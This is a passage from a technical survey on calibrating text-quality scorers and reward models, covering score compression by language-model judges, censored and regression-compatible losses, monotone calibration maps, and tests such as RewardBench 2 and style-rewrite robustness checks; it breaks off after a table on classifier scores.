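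Language-model judges make much larger errors of this kind. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this imbalance comes from general severity, since 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the human graders. The limits of the scale can't explain most of the rest, because the 216-point shortfall is an average over a fifth of the essays, few of which would have perfect marks.

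Rao and Callison-Burch found similar compression on essays rated for traits such as grammar and cohesion. When the human label rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level. The same comparison between two human raters gave a slope of 0.50. This comparison favors the judges, because the label they were measured against combines two ratings and is less noisy than either. A student trained on such scores would learn their narrow range, in addition to any distortion from its own head.

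A bounded head makes one-sided errors at the top of its scale, because an average over several possible levels must lie below the highest level. Adding more levels doesn't prevent this. An unclipped linear head can err in both directions, so a developer who wants the average quality of many texts should train one, average its raw scores and clip only the result. If the user needs a single grade for each text, the median may be better than the mean. A scorer with 80% of its probability on 5, 15% on 4 and 5% on 3 has a mean of 4.75 but a median of 5. Using the median reduces the shortfall for excellent texts, but it also gives a 5 to some texts that deserve a 4.

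### Ceilings

On a scale that ends at 5, a rating of 5 often means "at least 5". If raters give 5 to a competent answer, they can't rate an outstanding one higher, and the scorer learns that the two are equal. The same happens when a language model supplies the ratings and gives almost everything a high grade.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports this bunching. Judges often gave scores above 8 out of 10 to the responses people preferred, and only slightly lower scores to the ones people rejected. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in just 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%. These figures count ties as failures, so the low rates come more from tied scores than from judges scoring the rejected response higher.

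The crowding can also come from the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four judges scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while Qwen3-30B and especially the larger Qwen3-235B gave scores close to 10. Since the solutions were identical, the difference must come from the judges. A developer choosing a teacher can plot a histogram of its scores on a few hundred texts before paying for a million labels.

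Translation metrics can reach their maximum when scoring single sentences. Larionov and colleagues used their teacher model, xCOMET-XXL, to select the best 5% of 500,000 sentence pairs for each of three languages paired with English. The cut-off for Russian and German was 1.0, the highest possible score, so at least 25,000 pairs in each language had the same top score. The cut-off for Chinese was 0.85. A student model trained on such labels can't learn how to rank the tied pairs.

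Average scores for whole translation systems also bunch together. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) cites earlier evidence that COMET and related metrics have difficulty distinguishing between strong translations. *HardMTBench* (2026) compares 22 systems that translate between Chinese and English. On Chinese-to-English translations from FLORES-200, an established benchmark, the systems' xCOMET-XXL scores averaged 96.2 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between systems. On harder, more specialised texts, the average fell to 63.5 and the standard deviation rose to 3.8. The standard deviation of scores from a language-model judge also rose, but proportionally less, from 2.3 to 5.2. The lower xCOMET average is not a reliable measure of the harder translations' quality, because xCOMET is known to give low scores to unfamiliar kinds of text.

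Some bunching is correct, because many translations really are good. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people mark one strong system's errors on two test sets covering the same nine languages. Major errors appeared in 15.8% of segments in the 2024 set (7.6% for French) and 24.0% in the 2026 set. The researchers argue that when errors are this rare, differences in xCOMET scores come more from the metric's bias toward certain words than from mistakes.

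Their results for other systems fit that argument. Fourteen systems scored between 76.6 and 81.8 on xCOMET, and Google Translate came third. When a language model judged the same systems on the newer test, they scored between 68.2 and 84.4, and Google Translate came last. The two comparisons differ in texts, languages and metric, so they don't prove that xCOMET was wrong, but they show that a small lead among closely grouped scores can mean little.

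### The unused bottom of the scale

A scorer can also leave the bottom of its scale unused. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET-22 empty translations, which deserve 0 on its scale from 0 to 1. The empty translations scored 0.34 to 0.39 on average, depending on the languages, while a real system scored 0.80 to 0.86. For English to Chinese, six of the system's 2,075 translations scored lower than an empty translation of the same sentence.

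The likely reason is that the training data contained no empty translations. The range of ratings in the training data also affects the scores of ordinary translations. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the best-rated quarter of English-to-Chinese translations and retrained COMET, the average score on the same test set fell from 0.770 to 0.751. Removing the worst-rated quarter raised it to 0.789. They recommend a rule that scores empty translations 0. For a new scorer, adding empty and garbled texts rated 0 to the training data addresses the cause. This is another reason to include a nonsense level in graded candidate sets.

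### Making room at the top

Scores can cluster at the top of the scale because the sigmoid saturates, because the labels have a ceiling, or because the texts are equally good. If the raw scores, before the sigmoid, are well spread, saturation caused the cluster. If the raw scores are clustered too, people can compare pairs of texts from the cluster. If people mostly agree on which text is better, the texts differ in quality and the scale doesn't show the difference.

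More levels help if raters can describe what separates them, as with "correct" and "correct, and explains why the obvious alternative fails". A judge that gives only scores from 8 to 10 gains little from a scale that ends at 100. A new range can also shift a language model's scores for no good reason. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares a scale from 1 to 5 with one from 0.74 to 1.48, counting how often a score moves by more than 10 or 20 points after both are converted to a common scale. More capable judges were generally more consistent. With a small judge, it is worth checking a new range against human ratings before relabelling everything.

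If the ratings already exist, a developer can treat the end ratings as censored, meaning that the true value may lie beyond the recorded one. With an unbounded raw score $s$, the squared error for a text rated 5 becomes

$$\max(0,\;5-s)^2$$

and for a text rated 1 it becomes $\max(0,\;s-1)^2$. All other ratings keep the ordinary squared error. Suppose a scorer gives two texts rated 5 raw scores of 5.2 and 6.0. Ordinary squared error penalises them by 0.04 and 1.00 and pulls both towards 5, which removes the gap between them. The censored loss is zero for both, so the gap can remain. The Tobit model, which economists have used since 1958, is a smoother version based on the probability that the true value lies beyond the limit.

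The censored loss provides no information about the order of texts above 5, so it works best with a ranking loss on comparisons between strong texts. It is also wrong for scales on which nothing can deserve more than 5, such as a count of how many of five checklist items a response meets. If raters give 5 too generously, the censored loss lets the model score mediocre texts above 5, with no rating to bring those scores down.

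## Putting scores on a fixed scale, during training or after it

Ranking losses don't fix the overall level of the scores, and bounded outputs distort scores near the ends of the scale. For a score of 0.8 to mean a rating of 0.8, the developer has to use rated texts either during training or after it. They can add a regression loss to the ranking loss during training, or they can train the scorer first and then fit a curve on rated texts to convert its raw scores to ratings.

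### Why the two losses conflict

Suppose three responses to a prompt deserve 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a sigmoid turns each raw score $s_i$ into a score between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy on each text is lowest when the bounded score equals the true value $P_i$, so the best raw score is

$$s_i=\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

The softmax loss, the version of ListNet that doesn't exponentiate the ratings, is lowest when $s_i=\log P_i+c$, for any constant $c$. The two losses therefore have different best gaps between the raw scores:

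| Loss | Gap between 0.9 and 0.6 | Gap between 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Softmax over the list | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Both losses favour the same order, but no set of raw scores minimises both. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature inside the softmax doesn't fix this, because matching the first gap takes a temperature of 4.4 and matching the second takes 1.8.

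If the total loss is the softmax loss plus the three cross-entropies, it is lowest when the responses score 0.79, 0.64 and 0.37. The average is still 0.6, because the softmax gradients for a prompt sum to zero, but the range has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.42. The distortion also depends on the other texts in the set. If all three responses should score 0.9, scores of 0.9 minimize both losses. Training therefore pulls the same text towards 0.90 in one set and 0.79 in another, and no later correction can fully undo that.

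Many systems add the losses anyway. For example, *OneRank* (2026) describes an industrial recommendation model that adds a softmax loss for ranking to a sigmoid cross-entropy loss for calibrated probabilities.

### A ranking loss with the same optimum

Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by computing the shares from the bounded scores instead of the exponentials of the raw scores. With $p_i$ for the sigmoid of $s_i$ and $y_i$ for the label, their regression-compatible loss is

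$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i\bigl[-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_i y_i\log\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad C=\sum_j y_j$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the ranking part counts.

If each label equals the true value $P_i$, the scores $p_i=P_i$ minimise both the regression part and the ranking part for any $\alpha$. Each term of the regression part is lowest at $p_i=P_i$. The ranking part is a cross-entropy between two sets of shares, $P_i/\sum_j P_j$ and $p_i/\sum_j p_j$, and is lowest when the two sets are equal, as they are when $p_i=P_i$. In the example, the shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

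Scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 produce the same shares, so they are also optimal for the ranking part. The ranking part therefore leaves one scale factor per prompt free, and only the regression part can determine it.

Bai and colleagues extend the proof to noisy labels by replacing each label with its average, but this isn't exact because $C$ is also random. For example, if raters approve two texts 90% and 30% of the time, and each text gets one independent vote, the ranking part is lowest when the first score is 4.6 times the second, when it should be three times. Leaving out the division by $C$ removes this error. The error is very small when each label averages many raters.

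They tested the loss on three public datasets of search results and reduced every label to relevant or irrelevant. "Platt" means a sigmoid correction applied after training.

| Loss | Web30K NDCG | Web30K log loss | Web30K calibration error | Yahoo NDCG | Yahoo log loss | Yahoo calibration error | Istella NDCG | Istella log loss | Istella calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
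| Sigmoid only | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.122 | 0.685 | 0.430 | 0.181 | 0.656 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| Compatible ranking part only | 0.453 | 1.168 | 0.166 | 0.695 | 0.765 | 0.148 | 0.686 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| Softmax only | 0.458 | 23.772 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 15.996 | 0.247 | 0.684 | 60.591 | 0.956 |
| Softmax, then Platt | 0.458 | 0.610 | 0.133 | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.684 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| Sigmoid plus softmax | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.151 | 0.701 | 0.463 | 0.185 | 0.686 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
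| Regression-compatible | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.128 | 0.705 | 0.419 | 0.155 | 0.690 | 0.063 | 0.024 |

The regression-compatible loss has the highest NDCG on all three datasets, but its lead over the plain sum is at most 0.004. Most of the benefit comes from including any regression term. On Web30K, the plain sum lowers log loss from 23.8 to 0.62, and the compatible version lowers it only to 0.60. The ranking comparison also slightly favours the combined losses, because Bai and colleagues chose the sigmoid-only model by log loss and the combined ones by NDCG, after trying 13 values of $\alpha$.

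On Yahoo, 78% of the documents are relevant, so a model that always predicted 78% would have a log loss of about 0.53. The softmax scorer with a Platt correction ranks well, but its log loss of 0.504 is hardly better. Evidently, a single curve for all queries couldn't put the scores on a common scale.

On YouTube's search engine, the plain sum improved the ranking but made click predictions worse, lowering the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.37%. The compatible loss, with the same weight of 0.001, raised that area by 0.22% with almost the same gain in ranking, and YouTube adopted the compatible loss.

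### Whether this carries over to text encoders

The three public datasets represent each query and document as 136 to 700 numerical features rather than text, and the scorers are small three-layer networks. In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why such losses are harder to use with BERT-type rankers. Text collections with graded labels often have fewer than 100 queries, while Web30K has about 19,000 for training alone. A listwise loss also needs many texts in GPU memory at once, so when they trained a BERT ranker with an earlier calibrated softmax loss, they could use only a small fraction of the irrelevant documents. Distillation eases the shortage of labels because a teacher can score as many sets as the developer wants, but it doesn't reduce the memory that a listwise loss needs.

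In a direct comparison on a text-based ranker, the regression-compatible loss gave much worse calibration than a two-step method, which trains on order alone and then fits a correction to click rates. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison, which used 200 million product searches from the Polish marketplace Allegro. Calibration error, measured separately for each device type and then averaged, was 0.038 for the regression-compatible loss and 0.002 for the two-step method. NDCG was almost equal, at 0.506 and 0.508 respectively.

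The loss itself probably didn't cause this. The regression-compatible scorer's error barely changed when the weight on ranking rose from 0.001 to 0.1, and at 0.001 the loss is almost pure sigmoid cross-entropy, which should produce accurate click-rate predictions. The scorer also separated clicked from unclicked products better overall. Something in the training or the data probably shifted its scores, and a simple correction afterwards might have removed most of the error, though Bajger and colleagues don't report trying one.

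A scorer with a linear head can avoid the conflict without a special loss if its ranking loss is also minimized at $s_i=y_i$, where squared error is lowest. The original ListNet meets this condition because its optimum is $s_i=y_i+c$, which includes $c=0$. Margin ranking also meets it, as long as the margin is no larger than the smallest rating gap it covers. RankNet doesn't, because when the label is certain, increasing the higher-rated text's lead always lowers the loss.

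All of these combinations treat ratings as numbers, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter*, argue that grades are only ordered levels. They train a model to rank and predict grades together without assuming equal steps, and report a better trade-off between the two on several public datasets. A head with one output per level would be the natural way to do this in a text scorer.

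### Three curves for converting finished scores

If the scorer already exists, the developer can leave it unchanged and convert its output with a monotone map. For any kind of map, the developer runs the scorer on a set of rated texts it didn't train on, then chooses the map that brings the converted scores closest to the ratings.

Platt scaling, from 1999, uses a sigmoid with two parameters:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

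The slope $a$ stretches the scores and $b$ moves them up or down. For a scale from 1 to 5, the result is $1+4g(s)$. An optimiser finds $a$ and $b$ by minimising squared error or cross-entropy. For example, the narrow scorer gives 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to texts rated 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The best fit by squared error is roughly $a=97$ and $b=-48.5$, which turns the scores into 0.13, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.87. These are close to the ratings but not exact, because the relationship between these scores and ratings is a straight line and a sigmoid is curved.

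Beta calibration takes a score $u$ between 0 and 1 and has three parameters:

$$g(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+a\ln u-b\ln(1-u))}},\qquad a,b>0$$

Beta calibration returns $u$ unchanged when $a=b=1$ and $c=0$. Platt scaling has no setting that does this, so it distorts bounded scores that were already correct. It's better to use Platt scaling on raw scores and beta calibration on scores already between 0 and 1.

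Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error, without assuming any other shape. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by sorting the texts by score and going through their ratings in order. Whenever a rating is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging backwards until nothing decreases. For example, if the ratings in order of score are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the 0.6 and the 0.3 are in the wrong order, so both become 0.45. The result is 0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.9.

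The second and third texts now tie, although the scorer had given them different scores. Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, avoid such ties by adding a billionth of the original score to the converted one, which restores the order without visibly changing the value. New scores outside the fitted range also need a rule. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) follows the common one of giving them the converted value at the nearest end of that range.

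### What a cosine of 0.8 means

The clearest demonstration of monotone maps concerns sentence similarity, not text quality. Encoders turn sentences into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are. Many systems accept a pair when the cosine reaches a fixed value such as 0.8. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares the cosines from six encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1. For pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

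Tacheny then fitted the three maps for every encoder on 5,749 rated pairs and tested them on 1,379 others. The system accepts every pair it scores at 0.8 or more, and precision in the table is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Spearman | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, sigmoid map | Precision, raw | Precision, sigmoid map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
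| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 0.087 | 0.018 | 67% | 83% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 64% | 85% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 73% | 80% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 0.220 | 0.025 | 52% | 85% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 0.354 | 0.016 | 30% | 85% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 0.359 | 0.021 | 29% | 83% |

The e5-base encoder had the best ranking but nearly the worst values, with 83% of its cosines at 0.8 or higher. Beta calibration and isotonic regression lowered its error to 0.017 and 0.013. For every encoder, the errors of the three maps were within 0.004 of one another, so fitting a curve mattered far more than the choice of curve.

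The choice between sigmoid and beta calibration does matter at the top of the scale. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the sigmoid map can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which was below 1 for every encoder. People gave many pairs the top rating, but no sigmoid-converted score on the test set reached 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have accepted nothing. Beta calibration has no such limit because $-\ln(1-u)$ grows without bound as the cosine approaches 1. The sigmoid's limit is less of a problem for a quality scorer with an unbounded raw score, since large raw scores can map as close to 1 as needed.

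### How many ratings a map needs, and when it helps little

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, tried the same kind of correction on text quality. Claude Opus 4.5 graded art critiques from 1 to 5, and human experts graded 450 of them. The researchers fitted maps on up to 295 critiques and tested them on the other 155. The table shows the average distance from the human grade, with the spread over 30 random draws for the smaller samples.

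| Ratings used for fitting | Sigmoid map | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw grades) | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| 50 | 0.457 ± 0.014 | 0.461 ± 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.450 ± 0.009 | 0.445 ± 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.447 ± 0.004 | 0.443 ± 0.010 |
| 295 | 0.446 | 0.449 |

With 50 ratings, both maps did slightly worse on average than leaving the grades unchanged. Even with 295, the sigmoid map reduced the error by only 1.7%. The two maps differed by less than the spread in isotonic regression's results, so neither is clearly better, but the sigmoid's results varied less from sample to sample.

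A correction helps only with the part of the error that comes from the scale. Let $m(s)$ be the average rating of texts with raw score $s$. Then

$$E\bigl[(y-g(s))^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(m(s)-g(s))^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(y-m(s))^2\bigr]$$

The map $g$ appears only in the first term. The second term is the variation in ratings among texts with the same score. When $m$ is a straight line, it equals $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of the ratings, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation was 0.86 for e5-base and 0.45 for the art critiques. If the Pearson correlations are similar, even a perfect map leaves 26% of the variance unexplained for e5-base and 80% for the critiques. The e5-base cosines started far from the human scale, while Claude's grades were already near it. A developer can estimate both terms before collecting more ratings, and if the second is much larger, improving the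 scorer will help more than improving the map.

Larger studies of classifiers have found similar results. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested several maps on 21 types of model making yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. This is probably because isotonic regression can return exactly 0 or 1, which makes log loss enormous when the prediction is wrong. Squared error, which is more relevant for graded ratings, improved by an average of 3.7% with isotonic regression and 3.9% with beta calibration. The strongest models often got worse with any correction, partly because holding back data to fit the map left less for training.

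For a text scorer, a sigmoid is a sensible choice with a few hundred ratings, and isotonic regression with a few thousand. Fifty ratings are enough only if the raw scores are badly off. The rated texts also have to resemble the texts that will be scored in use. Suppose a scorer gives a raw score of 1 to two kinds of text that it can't tell apart, one deserving 0.9 and the other 0.3. If the rated set contains equal numbers of both, the map turns 1 into 0.6. But if nine in ten such texts are the better kind in use, the right value is 0.84. Graded candidate sets contain a large share of nonsense, so they are a poor basis for the map, however useful they are for training.

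### What no monotone map can repair

A monotone map can't reverse the order of two texts that the scorer ranked wrongly, though it can make them tie if it is flat between their scores. It also can't separate texts that are already tied, such as those whose sigmoid scores have rounded to 1.

Offsets that differ by prompt do the most damage, because the ranking within each prompt looks perfect. In the earlier example, two responses to one prompt got raw scores of 1 and 2 but should have scored 0.8 and 0.9, while two responses to another prompt got raw scores of 4 and 5 but should have scored 0.2 and 0.3. Pool-adjacent-violators merges all four, so the best monotone map returns the correct average, 0.55, for every text and is useless as a scorer.

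More flexibility in the curve doesn't help. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, built a neural network that can learn any smooth increasing curve. A function increases if its slope is positive everywhere, so the network computes the slope $h$ and adds it up:

$$U(s,x)=\beta+\int_0^{z(s)}h(t,x)\,dt,\qquad h>0$$

Here $z(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, $x$ holds features of the user and the item, and $\beta$ is a constant. The method then rescales $U$ and passes it through a sigmoid. The table shows calibration error on two datasets of clicks, with 8.1 million examples for fitting on Avazu and 17.1 million on AliCCP:

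| Correction | Avazu | AliCCP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0413 | 0.0202 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0109 | 0.0078 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0088 | 0.0078 |
| Monotone network, score only | 0.0080 | |
| Monotone network, score and features | 0.0033 | 0.0058 |

When the network's only input is the score, it does barely better than isotonic regression, even with millions of examples. The improvement comes from the features $x$, which let the curve differ from one example to the next. But because $x$ includes features of the item, the network can also reorder items, so it is partly a second ranking model.

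Bajger and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the order within each list. Their small network receives the raw score and features of the search, but nothing about the individual product, so it can raise or lower all the results of one search together. A penalty applies whenever the network's output falls as the raw score rises. Without the penalty, the correction noticeably changed the order in 2.2% of searches. With the penalty at full strength, it did so in none of 100,000 searches. On Allegro, the calibration error was 0.028 with Platt scaling, 0.026 with isotonic regression and 0.002 with this method, at the same NDCG.

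A text-quality scorer could use a vector for the prompt in the same way, but the network would need ratings for responses to thousands of prompts. On a fixed benchmark, a simpler method is to have people rate a few responses to each prompt and shift that prompt's scores by the average difference between the ratings and the scores. With three ratings and a typical error of 0.15 on each, the shift is uncertain by about 0.09, so it is worth making only when the offsets are clearly larger than 0.09.

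### The scale belongs to its raters

Tacheny also applied the maps, without refitting them, to two datasets with different raters and instructions. The original raters had judged how similar two sentences were. SICK-R's raters scored how related two sentences were from 1 to 5, while STR-2022's raters repeatedly picked the most and least related of four sentence pairs. The table shows calibration error before and after the sigmoid map.

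| Encoder | SICK-R, raw | SICK-R, converted | STR-2022, raw | STR-2022, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.056 | 0.086 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.137 |
| all-mpnet | 0.041 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.140 |
| bge-base | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.252 | 0.099 | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| gte-base | 0.262 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.083 |

For three of the six encoders, the converted scores were further from the new ratings than the raw cosines were. The converted scores were too low for all six, especially in the middle of the scale. Tacheny suggests that people who judge relatedness give higher ratings to pairs of sentences that are related but don't say the same thing. The sentences changed along with the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

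The encoders still agreed with one another after conversion: on STR-2022, the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.232 to 0.082, nearly as low as on the original data. A map therefore makes scorers comparable even where its values are wrong. That is enough for replacing one scorer with another, but not for telling users what a score means.

Quality ratings probably depend on the raters at least as much, and people use the same scale differently. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict how satisfied a particular user would be with each reply in a conversation, from 1 to 5. One of their corrections shifts the predictions so that their average equals the user's past average. Another keeps the predictions in order and gives them the same distribution as the user's past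 ratings. On a subset of 20 users, the shift raised agreement with the real ratings, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), from 0.281 to 0.339, and matching the distribution raised it to 0.337.

Both corrections assume that the user is as satisfied now as before. If a developer improves the chatbot and then matches the new scores to the old distribution, the improvement disappears from the results. To compare systems, the developer can fit the map on one reference set and apply it unchanged to every system.

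### Choosing between the two approaches

Adding a regression loss during training makes most sense when the ratings cover many prompts. Training can change how the encoder treats each prompt, so it can remove per-prompt offsets that no curve fitted to the finished scores could. It also adds little work if the developer was going to train the scorer anyway. Squared error plus ListNet is the simplest version with a linear head, and with a sigmoid head the regression-compatible loss improves on the plain sum of regression and ranking losses for little extra effort.

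A monotone map is the better choice when ratings are scarce, when someone else trained the scorer, or when different groups of readers need different scales. Retraining an encoder on a few hundred ratings can damage the ranking, whereas a monotone map preserves it, except that isotonic regression can create ties. If the raters change, refitting a sigmoid only requires estimating two parameters. After joint training, a map can also correct any remaining compression of the scores, if the developer has kept some rated texts out of training.

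A pooled map can still make scores less accurate for some groups. In the art study, the correction helped slightly overall but increased the error by 6.5% for critiques of Islamic art and 6.4% for Indian art. These figures are rough because some traditions had fewer than 20 test critiques, but they are a reason to check each type of text separately before using one map for all.

### Why a student needs its own map

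A distilled student can't simply reuse its teacher's map from raw scores to the fixed scale, even if it minimises squared error perfectly. Suppose the teacher gives two equally common kinds of text raw scores of 2 and 6, and the student, unable to tell them apart, gives both 4. If the teacher's correct map is an ordinary sigmoid, the correct scores are 0.88 and 0.998, which average 0.94, but the same map turns the student's 4 into 0.98. The student needs a flatter curve because it gives texts of different quality the same score. A student that learned only order or relative spacing may have raw scores on an entirely different scale, to which the teacher's map doesn't apply.

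Mixing the scores of two models without a separate map for each can make a ranking much worse. Wang, Qin and Zhang studied image search engines that gradually replace an old encoder with a new one, so that a single ranking uses scores from both. In one upgrade, the right image came first for 61.3% of queries at the start. This fell to 13.8% after the new encoder had processed 10% of the images, because one encoder's scores were systematically larger than the other's. Fitting a separate isotonic map for each encoder brought it back to 61.4% without changing the vectors. A text filter runs the same risk if a small student scores everything and a large teacher rescores the doubtful cases.

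The teacher can supply enough data to fit the student's map, which leaves the scarce human ratings for checking the result. The teacher can score 100,000 unrated texts, and its own map converts those scores to the human scale. Isotonic regression of the converted values on the student's raw scores then gives the student's map. Any error in the teacher's map carries over to the student's, so the teacher's map has to be right first. The developer should also refit the student's map after removing layers or storing the weights in fewer bits, since both can shift the raw scores without changing the ranking much.

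## Testing a finished scorer

A scorer can get the order, level or spread of its scores wrong while getting the other two right, so the developer needs several tests. These must use texts that were not used to train the scorer, choose its final version or fit its map. A good basic set has five responses to each of 100 prompts, with ratings from two people for every response. With two ratings, the developer can measure how closely people agree, which is a fair standard for the scorer.

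### Order within a prompt

The first test checks whether the scorer can tell good responses from bad ones. It compares the scorer's ranking with people's for each prompt, then averages the results across prompts. The scorer fails if it does no better than a crude rule, such as choosing the longer response, or if it agrees with people much less often than two people agree with each other. On 400 pairs, accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so small differences between scorers may be due to chance.

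Public benchmarks add harder cases. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the scorer must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of the 50% it would get with two responses. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*.

The sixth area, Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If "red" gets 2.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.4, the order is correct, but the gap between the two equally good answers is 0.5, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 0.1.

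Ties can expose a weakness that doesn't show up on other tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares language models as judges for training a chatbot. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 44.0% on Ties and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 76.0%, a difference that accounts for half of the smaller model's 10.6-point deficit on the whole benchmark. On JudgeBench, another test of judges, the smaller model scored slightly higher, 79.1% to 77.5%.

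A general benchmark can't replace testing on texts from the scorer's own field. Some fields now have specialised benchmarks, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal tasks.

### Comparability across prompts

*RewardBench 2* compares responses only within a prompt, so a scorer could add a different arbitrary constant to its scores for every prompt and still get full marks. You can detect these constants by subtracting the average rating from the average score for each prompt and measuring how much the differences vary between prompts.

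Some of the variation in the offsets is noise in the ratings. If each rating has a typical error of 0.15, the average of five has an error of about 0.067. An observed standard deviation of 0.14 then implies a true one of $\sqrt{0.14^2-0.067^2}$, or about 0.12. With offsets of that size, an otherwise perfect scorer would misorder two responses to different prompts about 12% of the time when their true quality differs by 0.2, which makes it unfit for a filter with one cut-off.

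An easier check needs no ratings. The tester gives the scorer one good and one off-topic response to each prompt, then counts how often an off-topic response outscores a good response to a different prompt, which should almost never happen.

### Calibration in each part of the scale

An average calibration error mostly reflects the part of the scale where most texts fall, and can hide large errors at the ends. A better test draws the same number of texts, such as 50, from each tenth of the scale. Choosing texts by their scores doesn't bias the result, because the comparison is made within each score range. If the ratings of 50 texts in a range have a standard deviation of about 0.2, their average has a margin of error of about 0.06. A larger gap between the range's average score and average rating is a failure. The top and bottom ranges are the ones to check first.

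The encoder that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained to judge whether answers are correct shows why the ends of the scale matter. They found its probabilities reasonably calibrated, and dividing the raw scores by 1.75 made the calibration nearly perfect. The division barely changes a probability of 0.60, which becomes 0.56, but it lowers 0.99 to 0.93. If the corrected figure is right, about 7% of the answers that the encoder scored 0.99 were wrong, rather than 1%.

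### Agreement with people as well as with the teacher

Developers often report how well a student matches its teacher, which says surprisingly little about how well it matches people. If the student's correlation with the teacher is $r_{ST}$ and the teacher's correlation with people is $r_{TP}$, the student's correlation with people can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{ST}\,r_{TP}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{ST}^2)(1-r_{TP}^2)}$$

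If the student's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the teacher's, and the teacher's have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, the student's correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The developer should therefore test both models against the same human ratings. If the student agrees with people much less than the teacher does, distillation has lost something important. If both agree poorly, the project needs a better teacher.

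Yes-or-no labels leave less uncertainty about how well a distilled model agrees with people. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' encoder agreed with its teacher on 98.5% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If the teacher's 97.5% agreement with people holds for the same answers, the encoder must agree with people on at least 96% of them.

### Stability when only the style changes

A scorer may respond to the style that good texts usually have. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on grades from Llama, and on two similar classifiers from Nvidia. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length.

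| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

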